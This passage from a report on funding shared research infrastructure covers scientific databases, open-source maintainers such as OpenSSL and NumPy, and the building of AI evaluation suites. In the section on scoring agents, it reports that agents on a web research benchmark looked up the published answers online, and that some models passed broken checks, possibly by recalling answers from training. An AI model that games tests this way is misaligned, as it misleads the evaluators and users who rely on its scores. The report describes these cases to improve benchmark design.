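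Nobody had agreed on a successor. Members of CVE's board launched a CVE Foundation to take over the work, and Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* noted that many other bodies had volunteered. The European Union launched its own database, and some private firms reserved blocks of numbers.

These efforts made a total stop less likely, but several rival successors could have issued different numbers for the same new flaw. Copying the existing list would have been easy, but keeping everyone on the same numbers for new flaws was harder. The Protein Data Bank's partners avoid this problem by committing to a single archive with one system of identifiers.

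CVE's position improved in 2026. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The board learned in January that the money would last well beyond March, but even board members have not seen the terms, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. CVE still has one main payer, and its users can't check how much warning they would get if its funding were threatened again.

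### Estimates of what the data are worth

Economists have tried to estimate the value of several of these free datasets, and their estimates far exceed the cost of upkeep. Burley and colleagues cite a study of the Protein Data Bank by a research office at Rutgers University, which also houses the main US centre. The study estimated that replacing the archive's contents would have cost more than $13 billion in 2017, or about $97,000 per structure. The US centre's current funding is about $43 a year for each structure now in the archive.

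The Rutgers office also estimated what the centre's website was worth to its users. It took the time that people in each country spent on the site and with its data, then multiplied that by average pay:

use value = sum over all countries of (hours spent × hourly pay and benefits).

The estimated value was about $5.5 billion a year, several hundred times the centre's federal grants. This assumes that an employer wouldn't pay people to spend time on something worth less than their wages.

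Under this method, the website's measured value would double if it became slower and users needed twice as long to find a structure. The method also counts all the time spent on the US site as value, although many users could get the same files from Europe or Japan if that site closed.

To try to avoid these problems, economists can instead ask users how much they would pay for access, how much compensation they would want for losing it, or how much working time it saves them. *The economic impact of open science*, a 2025 review, reports results from all three methods. One study valued the time that researchers save by using the US centre's data and services at $2.5 billion a year.

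The same review describes two studies of the European Bioinformatics Institute by Beagrie and Houghton. The institute runs the Protein Data Bank's European centre along with many other databases. For 2015, they valued the time users spent on its services (the "use value") at £270 million and users' willingness to pay at £322 million. Their later update, based on a survey with almost 5,000 responses, put use value at £5.5 billion a year and willingness to pay at £1.25 billion. Estimates of the value of the time saved ranged from £2.6 billion to £11 billion. Growth in the service alone cannot explain a twentyfold rise in use value. The studies are good evidence that the data are worth far more than they cost, but their exact totals deserve little weight.

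Such totals don't secure funding, mainly because the value goes to people other than the payer. An hour saved in a drug company's laboratory in Basel brings no money to the NSF. The US government pays for CVE, but companies and governments everywhere use it. Esposito and Zhang's model describes the same problem of captured value, but with a private producer instead of a public agency.

The estimates also compare a working database with none at all, whereas an agency usually has to decide whether to renew a grant in full, trim it or leave it to someone else. The agency may reasonably suspect that others will pay for an essential resource. Subscribers found TAIR useful enough to pay for it after the NSF stopped, which made the grant easier to withdraw without losing the database.

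### Choices for a builder

The four datasets differ in how much warning they would have of a loss, and in what would happen next.

| | Who decides whether the money continues | Warning if it stops | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Separate funders in the US, Europe and Japan | Grant end dates, often years ahead | The remaining centres, by agreement |
| TAIR | Each subscribing institution | The end of each subscription | Another group, starting from the older public data |
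| arXiv | Foundations, agencies and members | Three to five years for the newest large gifts | Two preservation services, for existing papers |
| CVE | One US agency | About a day in 2025 | Several volunteers, with no prior agreement |

A builder should want several funders that decide independently whether to keep paying. Two agencies under the same government, or two foundations with the same donor, may withdraw together. Staggering the end dates of their commitments also reduces the risk. Suppose four funders each pay a quarter of a service's costs for four years. The service could lose all its income at once if the commitments end together, but only a quarter at a time if one ends each year. A reserve equal to one year's spending could then cover the loss of a single funder for four years.

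Funding commitments should be long enough to allow time to find a replacement. CVE's board waited about nine months, from April 2025 to January 2026, to hear that its funding was settled, even though neither the payer nor the operator had changed. TAIR needed a year after its switch to become self-sustaining. Twelve months' written notice from each large funder therefore seems a sensible minimum. A funder that can't promise this could instead pay for a final year in advance.

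Copies are cheap compared with staff, and a builder can arrange them before any sign of trouble. Published test questions and software can be stored at several sites in different countries, as protein structures are. Private test questions need something closer to arXiv's dark archives, with a trusted body holding a sealed copy and a written rule for when it may open it. The service should also occasionally try restoring itself from a copy, since a backup may be incomplete or need software that nobody kept.

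A copy does not keep a dataset up to date, so the builder also needs a successor that could carry on the work. The best candidate already does part of that work, as each Protein Data Bank centre does, because its staff know the software and the rules. The agreement with the successor should transfer the service's name and numbering system to it alone, so that rivals do not start issuing conflicting versions. It should also specify who will pay the successor's staff for the first year. The Protein Data Bank's 2013 charter obliged the surviving centres to divide up a failed partner's duties but provided no money for the extra work.

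## Maintaining open research software

If the Protein Data Bank lost one of its centres, trained staff at the others could carry on. Much of the free software that websites and laboratories use has no such backup, and only one or two people may know the code well enough to repair it. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source software, but its maintainers fix faults, issue new versions and decide which changes to accept. Evaluation software such as Inspect, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, is open source, so a public service that uses it will depend on its maintainers.

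### Why so few people do the work

Free software has the same free-rider problem as published tests. Gates (2025) argues in *EU STF Feasibility Study Presentation* that market failures leave open-source software chronically short of investment and that public funding is essential to overcome them.

Many users also don't know what software they depend on. A programmer who installs one tool often gets dozens of others that it needs, called dependencies, and may never look at their names. A company can rely on a piece of software for years and first hear of it when it fails.

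Recruiting help is also slow. A newcomer might write a useful feature in a weekend, but a maintainer has to check it and then look after it for years. People need long experience with the code before they can safely approve others' changes. In 2015 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, said that a couple of people did most of the upkeep of the Network Time Protocol, which keeps the world's computer clocks in step.

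Programmers use the term "bus factor" for the number of people who would have to leave before a project stalled. If each of n maintainers has the same chance p of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unconnected, then

chance that all of them leave = pⁿ.

Suppose each maintainer has a 20 percent chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing everyone within the year is then 20 percent with one maintainer, 4 percent with two, and 0.8 percent with three. Adding the second maintainer accounts for most of the reduction. But if a single grant pays everyone, their decisions to leave are not independent, because they may all need new jobs in the same month.

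### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts data passing between computers, and many websites use it to protect passwords and card numbers. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including its secret keys. Large companies and government agencies had used the code throughout the two years the fault was there, and none of them had reported it.

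OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, estimated that this would buy around 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged companies, it would have bought eight hours.

The developers also earned money from consulting, though never as much as $1 million in a year. Steve Marquess, who had founded a company to handle this work, said that only one person worked solely on the software (KALW, 2014). Most contracts paid for specific work, such as a feature the customer wanted, and left nothing for reviewing old code. Marquess also had about $100,000 of signed work that nobody was free to do. More money would not have solved the problem quickly, because so few people had the skills.

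After Heartbleed, about 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000 in a single week. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers.

A few weeks after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large companies funded neglected software that the internet relies on. According to OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology, 19 companies committed almost $4 million to the first pool. The fund paid two OpenSSL developers to work full time for three years, and Linux Foundation (2014) listed a security audit of OpenSSL among its first projects. The fund also made possible the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years.

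OpenSSL (2023) later published an account of its finances. The developers were grateful for the fund but always regarded it as a stopgap. They tried selling work on specific features, but this did not bring in a reliable income. Sponsorship helped pay for equipment but varied too much from year to year for them to hire anyone. Since 2020 their main income has come from support contracts, which companies buy to get technical help, fixes for versions that OpenSSL has otherwise retired, or a certificate that their products meet a US government standard for encryption.

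| Date | People paid to work full time | Main source of their pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 1 | Consulting contracts |
| Three years after Heartbleed | 2 from the industry fund | Technology companies, through the fund |
| August 2023 | 8 | Just over 70 support contracts |
| End of 2025 | 21 staff, not all necessarily full time | Support contracts |

The last row comes from OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the company that now sells the contracts. It took no donations or sponsorship in 2025 and nearly broke even.

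In 2023 there were about nine contracts for each full-time worker. A project with contracts of similar size would need about 18 to employ two maintainers, and few research tools have that many business customers. It would also have to keep finding new ones. OpenSSL Corporation reports that 86 percent of its customers renew. If a project began with 70 contracts and kept 86 percent of them each year, after five years it would have

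70 × 0.86⁵ ≈ 33.

Some of OpenSSL's customers pay for security support because they still run old versions. An evaluation service could also sell technical support, but there would be less demand for old tests.

A separate non-profit, the OpenSSL Foundation, still raises donations. When it announced its first annual report, it credited Bloomberg, Microsoft, Mercedes-Benz and other sponsors with helping it expand its paid staff (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). Sponsorship can evidently pay for some jobs once a project is famous enough, but the company funded by support contracts wrote more than two-thirds of the contributions to OpenSSL that the project paid for in 2025.

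### NumPy, its sponsor and its grants

NumPy is a Python library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Much of scientific computing, including many AI tools, relies on it. Volunteers write much of it, along with researchers who are paid mainly for other work. An informal group like this cannot easily sign a contract, employ a developer or accept a charitable gift.

Fiscal sponsorship avoids this problem. An established charity receives money for the project, holds it and pays the bills, usually keeping a percentage to cover its own costs. NumFOCUS, a US charity for scientific software, does this for NumPy. The OpenSSL Foundation asked another charity, Software in the Public Interest (SPI), for a similar arrangement. SPI's resolution inviting OpenSSL to join covers accepting donations, holding funds and paying expenses (SPI, 2025). A sponsor makes it easier to accept money, but the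 project still has to find the money and the programmers.

NumPy received some of its funding from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. When the initiative launched its programme for essential scientific software, it offered one-year grants for work such as hiring another developer, improving documentation or training new contributors. In one round of 32 grants, six went to projects sponsored by the charity NumFOCUS, including NumPy. Volunteers keep the project going between grants, NumFOCUS acts as its legal entity, and the grant pays for a period of concentrated work.

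The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Essential Open Source Software programme made 193 grants worth $51.8 million over its first five rounds, or about $268,000 each on average. *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* reports that maintainers of established projects generally felt able to handle the technical work but wanted more help with managing the project, attracting contributors and securing its future. The funder was assessing its own programme, and grantees may hesitate to criticise a funder they hope to approach again. But a wish to please the funder seems unlikely, alone, to explain why they played down the need for more programming.

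It is unclear whether the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science* programme will continue. Its sixth call closed on 17 October 2023, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. In July 2026 the initiative's page for the programme still described it in the present tense but named no open call. If no other call opened in between, a project counting on a seventh round had already waited almost three years.

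OpenSSL's three years of money from the industry fund ended well before support contracts became its main source of income in 2020, and its developers had to try several other ways of raising money. A one-year grant allows much less time. If hiring a developer takes three months, the project gets nine months of work, and the developer will probably spend some of that time looking for another job.

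### Public money from Germany

Germany pays for software maintenance out of its federal budget. It set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and later made it part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency. Wikipedia's *Sovereign Tech Agency* puts the budget at €13 million for 2022 and about €22 million for 2023. Heise's *Budget 2025* gives €17 million for 2024 and about €19 million for 2025. Funding fell by almost a quarter from 2023 to 2024, and politicians reconsider it in each budget.

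Projects apply to the agency, which looks for technology that many other systems depend on and that lacks the resources to stay secure. Heise's *More than funding* reported 500 applications for a total of €114 million, nearly five times the €23.5 million the fund had provided by then. Groh and Krakenbürger say in *The Sovereign Tech Fund* that this money went to more than 60 technologies, an average of at most about €390,000 each.

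According to another copy of Wikipedia's *Sovereign Tech Agency*, OpenBLAS, which does fast matrix calculations for NumPy, received €263,000. The Python Package Index, from which programmers download NumPy and many other libraries, received €1,056,672. Log4j, a logging tool with a security flaw that caused worldwide alarm in 2021, received €596,160.

These payments generally cover an agreed piece of work for a set time. For example, OSS Funded's *Issue #8* (2026) reported an investment of more than €1.2 million in KDE, a family of desktop software, over 2026 and 2027. The Sovereign Tech Agency's fellowship is closer to a salary because it supports maintainers themselves. In March 2026 the agency's *Investing in the infrastructure of the 21st century* announced that the fellowship would expand and invited community managers and technical writers to apply along with maintainers. The Chan Zuckerberg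 grantees wanted much the same help.

It is harder to say how well the agency's spending works. A feasibility study for a similar European Union fund presented the agency as a model, and Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) called it a "success story". The proposed fund would invest in maintenance, security and improvements, identify the software that Europe most depends on, and strengthen the open-source community. However, OpenForum Europe acknowledged that GitHub, which hosts open-source code, helped pay for the study and that the agency's own staff helped shape it. The study argues for more public funding but is not an independent evaluation.

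The agency could run a better test with the applications it already has by comparing the projects it funded with similar ones it turned down. It could measure how quickly each project fixed its security flaws and how many active maintainers each had two years after the funding ended. The number of technologies funded is a poor measure of either.

### What each kind of funding covers

| | Routine bug fixing | Security | New features | Salaries | How long it lasts |
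|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fund for OpenSSL | Yes, through salaries | An audit | Not the main purpose | Two developers | Three years |
| OpenSSL support contracts | Yes | Yes, including old versions | Some | Yes | Until customers stop renewing |
| Chan Zuckerberg grants | Yes | Possible | Yes | Often possible | One year in the first call |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Within agreed work | Yes | Some | Fellowships for a few people | A set period, such as two years |
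| One-off audit | No | Finds faults | No | No | Once |
| A company's own engineers | Where the company needs it | Where the company needs it | Yes | The company pays | Until its priorities change |

Support contracts come closest to paying for routine work indefinitely, but they require customers. The other kinds of funding either end on a fixed date or let a company choose the work.

An audit is useful only if somebody can act on the results. OSTIF (2026), a non-profit, arranges audits for open-source projects by finding security specialists and managing their work. The specialists then give the maintainers a list of faults. A project that spent its whole security budget on the audit would have no money left in that budget to fix them.

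### Overwork and abandonment

Most of the evidence about maintainers leaving comes from individual cases, which show what can go wrong but not how often. One alarming recent case involved XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. One man had maintained it for years and had told users that his health limited what he could do. A contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes for about two years, gained permission to release new versions, and then hid a backdoor in two of them. An engineer discovered it by chance in March 2024, before most systems had installed the affected versions.

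Other struggling projects recover. In *SparkleShare Finds Funding*, Hall (2026) describes how a grant revived a file-sharing program and notes that this works only if maintainers can find the support. Projects that never find it get less attention, so success stories probably make recovery look more common than it is.

Paid staff can also leave a project dependent on a few people. PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, relies heavily on the PHP Foundation's small team, even though the foundation has many funders. *The PHP Foundation Impact and Transparency Report 2025* (Barron, 2026) counts 536 sponsors and individual contributors, and attributes about 42 percent of the year's changes to PHP's core to the foundation. One of the foundation's developers wrote roughly 16 percent of the proposed changes that the project accepted.

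AI is adding to maintainers' work. The Linux Foundation (2026) warned that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale at which people find security flaws, leaving maintainers with an unprecedented number of reports. OSS Funded likewise described reports arriving faster than teams could sort them. Someone has to read every report, including the mistaken ones, so a maintainer who managed alone in 2023 may be unable to do so now, even if the software has hardly changed.

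### Will the companies that use it pay?

Some companies pay to protect the software they rely on. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, allocated $1 million to maintainers, foundations and its own dependencies in October 2026, as Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) reported. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Linux Foundation's security programmes a combined $12.5 million in March 2026.

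Some companies lend staff instead. OpenSSL 3.5 added encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and OpenSSL (2025) honoured four developers for that work. Two of them were Oracle employees, and OpenSSL called Oracle's role "essential". Oracle could also use the new encryption in its products.

Let's Encrypt is a stronger example because it provides a continuing service. It issues free certificates that let browsers connect securely to websites, and more than 750 million sites use them. Nearly 100 companies and organisations support the non-profit that runs it, according to Newsroom America's *ISRG, the Nonprofit Behind Let's Encrypt, Outlines Ways to Donate* (2026). Yet when it had to prepare its certificates for quantum computers, its largest single investment came from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which committed more than €1 million through 2027 (Newsroom America, *Let's Encrypt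 Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years*, 2026).

OpenSSL's funding before 2014 is the clearest evidence against relying on companies. Many of the world's richest firms used the software, yet donations stayed tiny until a disaster threatened their systems. Companies can also withdraw help for reasons unrelated to the project. DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, decided to end its free credits for open-source projects, according to a news item published beside Linux Magazine's *Who pays free crypto developers?*. A project that relied on those credits would have to pay for its servers or move.

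Companies seem most willing to pay for features they want, help with their own systems, and security after a scare. They pay less reliably for the routine work that prevents security problems. Some maintainers have responded by changing what they sell. The maintainers of upki, a tool for checking website certificates outside the browser, offer yearly sponsorships of $15,000 to more than $150,000 to pay for their time, and refuse to sell individual features. Sponsors can discuss priorities every quarter. This seems a sensible model for shared evaluation software, although the offer alone does not show that enough companies will accept it.

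### What to budget for in the first year

A builder should budget for two maintainers from the start, each able to release a new version without the other. Their contracts should end on different dates. If the money covers only one full-time salary, two half-time maintainers would be safer than one full-time maintainer, provided both can stay.

Maintainers should have a good part of their time, perhaps half, free of promised features so they can review other people's changes, sort through security reports and keep up with changes in the software's dependencies. If a grant application assigns every hour to something new, they will have to do this work on evenings and weekends. Someone also has to write the documentation, answer users and train contributors. The Chan Zuckerberg findings suggest that a part-time coordinator may help more than a third programmer.

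The first year's budget should also include a security audit and enough maintainer time to fix the problems it finds. If a fiscal sponsor holds the money, the budget should include its fee. Donated servers and cloud credits should be listed at their replacement cost.

The builder should set aside several months' pay for when the first grant ends, because even OpenSSL needed more than three years to find a dependable income.

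## Building and renewing shared evaluation suites

Good maintainers can keep evaluation software working for years, but the tests it runs may stop being useful much sooner. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a published test with a fixed set of tasks) of 500 programming problems. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and advised others to do the same.

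Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem in an open-source program. The model receives the program's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. Anyone building a similar benchmark must decide what to measure, find and check the tasks, write software to run them, score the answers, publish the results and eventually replace the tasks.

### Choosing what to measure

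The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that France's evaluation institute has published for teams with little money. Evaluators should ask what decision their results will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, needs to know whether a model can repair a large program. Exam questions about programming would be cheaper to write but would not measure that ability. Evaluators should also start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something.

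A public service should also look for subjects that others neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 entirely from outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly.

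Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this difference, because the researchers found outside work by searching for studies of these seven subjects but counted developers' reports even if they covered none of them. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, which doesn't establish whether the evaluation was done well.

The figures for developers are low even without the comparison. Only 8 percent of their reports, about 15 of the 186, covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often ran evaluations only if doing so would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

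Outsiders can test a model for bias or offensive content by sending it questions, but they need the developer's records to learn how much energy its training used or what its data workers earned. A shared suite could therefore fill only some of these gaps. It could help most with models from smaller countries and companies, since outside evaluators mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones.

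### Writing and checking the tasks

SWE-bench Verified takes both its problems and its scoring rules from the history of software projects. The model gets the code as it stood before programmers fixed a problem, and automated checks then test whether the model's repair works and whether it has broken anything else. Collecting tasks this way takes little work because the programmers have already written the checks. However, they wrote them for their own repair, so the checks may reject a different repair that works just as well.

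When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it tried to remove tasks whose checks rejected working answers. It later audited 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6 percent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82) still had such checks. That is about a sixth of the whole benchmark, even if every other task was sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

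SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. It covers four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified covers only Python, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI reported that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and found about 30 percent of the tasks broken. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026.

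A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70 percent, so the model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks may have had checks that were too lenient. On others, the model may have guessed the specific answer the checks required, or remembered it from training.

Builders can catch some of these faults with little effort before they publish. They can write several correct answers to each task and see whether the checks accept all of them. They can also run a program that does nothing and see how many tasks it passes. Such a program passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

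### The shared software and who pays for it

The software that runs a benchmark is often called a harness. For a SWE-bench task, it sets up an isolated copy of the faulty program, lets the model edit the code, runs the checks and records everything that happened. Writing a new harness for every benchmark would waste a lot of work, so evaluators share a few general ones.

| Tool | Maintainer | What it provides | Who pays for upkeep |
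|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Parts for building and running tests | The UK government |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs, a non-profit | Ready-made tests that run on Inspect | Institute contracts and a small grant in 2025; unclear since |
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Standard tests for language models | Unclear |
| HELM | Stanford University | Tests of a model across many uses | Unclear |
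| Every Eval Ever | EvalEval Coalition | Results in a common format | Apparently the host organisations and contributors' employers |

The UK AI Security Institute made Inspect open source in May 2024. That November it launched Inspect Evals with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety projects. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described a collection of dozens of tests. The collection had more than 90 by September 2025, when its users included the British and American government institutes.

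The institute had been paying Arcadia Impact since January 2025 to maintain the collection. For autumn 2025, Arcadia asked for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers to three. It got £53,000 for three months, enough for only 1.2. Arcadia had promised to answer bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It estimated that meeting that deadline most of the time would take at least 68 hours of programmers' work, presumably each week, and expected to have fewer than 45.

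Arcadia then raised $50,000 through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. This brought its budget to about £90,000 for roughly three full-time staff over three months, or £360,000 a year at the same rate. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the donors, argued that a large funder should take over and provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

The money paid for work that few users would notice until it stopped. Researchers often publish a test with poor code and then move on to other work. An update to one widely used library had stopped some of the tests in Inspect Evals from running. Other faults changed the results without an error message, so users had to check a test themselves before they could trust it.

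By November 2026 Generality Labs had taken over inspect-evals. It now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance and asks everyone else to report problems and include a record of the faulty run. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) also invites people who write new tests to list them in a register that points to their own code. This should give the maintainers less to review, but users will have to rely more on each test's author to keep it working.

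### Scoring the answers

Two evaluators can run the same benchmark on the same model and get very different scores. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 under one harness and 48.8 under another. Harnesses may word the questions differently, or compare only the letter of an answer instead of its full text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a score means little without a record of how the evaluator produced it.

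Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps, are harder to score. Their results also depend on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched agents' logs for behaviour that a final score would not show. On a benchmark of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the published answers online.

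They also found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench contained some of the benchmark's tasks as examples, and they had to discard the results of evaluations they had already paid for. Another AI model did most of the searching through the logs, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. Reading a few logs before a full run would be cheaper still.

### What agent evaluations cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is one of the best-documented large evaluation runs. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models made 21,730 task attempts, spread across hundreds of rented machines so that the run took hours instead of weeks. The run cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. Foundations and Princeton University programmes funded the project, and OpenAI provided free use of its models.

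*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later put the cost of 242 full agent runs at about $46,000. This figure came mostly from recounting the same leaderboard after it had grown, so it supports the original accounts but is not a repeat of the experiment.

The average hides huge differences. Hugging Face compiled these figures for evaluating one model or agent on a whole benchmark once:

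| Benchmark | What it contains | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

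Spending more does not reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42 percent. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of this benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

HAL generally ran each combination once, and a single run is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. On TAU-bench, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating all of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 for each model. By April 2026 HAL had stopped adding new models so that it could work on reliability.

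Builders can save money by running fewer tasks, but how much they save depends on the kind of test. HELM's first release tested 30 models on 42 sets of questions and cost about $100,000. Researchers later found that they could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with a hundredth of the computing or less. The savings were smaller for agents, whose results vary much more from run to run. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of past agents had solved, which cut the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change in the rankings.

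Prices can also fall quickly. OpenAI's o3 model became 80 percent cheaper after its release. Builders should still be careful about budgeting for lower bills, because newer benchmarks tend to have longer tasks and newer agents often use more computing power on each one.

### Publishing results that others can reuse

Evaluators often pay to repeat runs because the earlier team published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, set up Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to reduce this waste. It provides a standard format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them.

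For a run of SWE-bench Verified, the record would state who ran it, which model version they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and how they calculated the score. A second file can hold every task and answer. Contributors can leave some fields blank. Software automatically converts results from Inspect, HELM and the EleutherAI harness, so contributing takes little extra work.

By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the older results often lack important details. For example, 98 percent do not identify the service that ran the model, even though the same model can give different answers on different services.

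Answers to individual questions are especially useful when two scores disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the answers with the official ones. They found two faults that they could not have found from the final scores alone. On one test, the same instructions had selected different questions. On another, the official files contained empty answers from a model called Pythia, which had scored zero for them. The new run produced real answers and slightly better scores.

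The coalition has also built a website for reading the records. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site presents 101,843 results and marks what evaluators left out. The site keeps developers' scores separate from outsiders' scores for the same model. It leaves a space blank if nobody has published a result, so readers can see which models and risks still need testing.

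The closure of two popular websites in 2025 had already made old results harder to find. In March, Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had run the same tests on more than 13,000 open-weight models over about two years. It considered the tests increasingly out of date and worried that developers would keep working towards the wrong goals. The old results stayed online, but developers of small models lost a free service that tested their work on the same terms as everyone else's.

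Papers with Code closed in July. The site, owned by Meta, linked research papers to their software and kept tables of the best results on thousands of benchmarks. Copies of its data survived because the site had released the data for anyone to reuse. Hugging Face, working with Meta, opened a page of popular new papers as a partial replacement. But links to the old tables stopped working, and nobody took over updating the full set of tables.

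The replacements for both sites depend heavily on one company, Hugging Face. It hosts the Every Eval Ever database, helps host the coalition behind it, and displays scores on models' pages through its own Community Evals service. A builder who relies on these records should keep a complete copy elsewhere.

### When to retire a test

Eighteen months after SWE-bench Verified launched, OpenAI advised people to stop using it. The reasons included faulty checks and contamination. Its tasks came from public code that many developers use to train models. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmers' repair for at least some tasks, so a high score might partly reflect memory. Keeping tasks secret is the usual remedy, though it makes them harder for outsiders to check.

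Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks by comparing the first- and fifth-ranked models. If s₁ and s₅ are their scores and n is the number of tasks, then

uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / uncertainty

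saturation = e^(−R²).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means the benchmark separates the leading models less well. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Standard statistics would divide by the number of tasks, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top model scores 80 percent on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 75 percent. Their formula gives a saturation of about 0.85, which makes the benchmark look nearly useless for comparing the two models. Dividing by n would give about 0.03, suggesting that the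 benchmark can still distinguish them.

When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by dividing by n instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from least to most saturated changed little. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their total. They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, though the formula itself produces some of that pattern. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, which may justify paying more for good tasks.

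Saturation can be good news if it means models have really mastered a useful skill. A service might then keep a short version of the test to check that later models still have that skill, and spend its money on harder tests.

Case law does not need this kind of renewal. New judgments interpret older ones, so a collection usually becomes more useful as it grows. An evaluation service's old results may also become more useful over time, even after the service retires the tests, because researchers can use them to study how models have changed.

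Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding, before publishing a benchmark, when to revise or retire it. A builder could review each test every six months and start work on a replacement once the leading models' scores differ by less than the margin of error. Waiting until the test is completely saturated would leave the builder without a useful test while writing and checking new tasks.

The old and new tests should also overlap for a while, because models run only on the old test cannot be compared with models run only on the new one. Running nine models once on a benchmark as expensive as Online Mind2Web, which averaged about $450 a run, would cost roughly $4,000. The builder should budget for these runs along with the new tasks and do them before developers withdraw the older models, as they often do.

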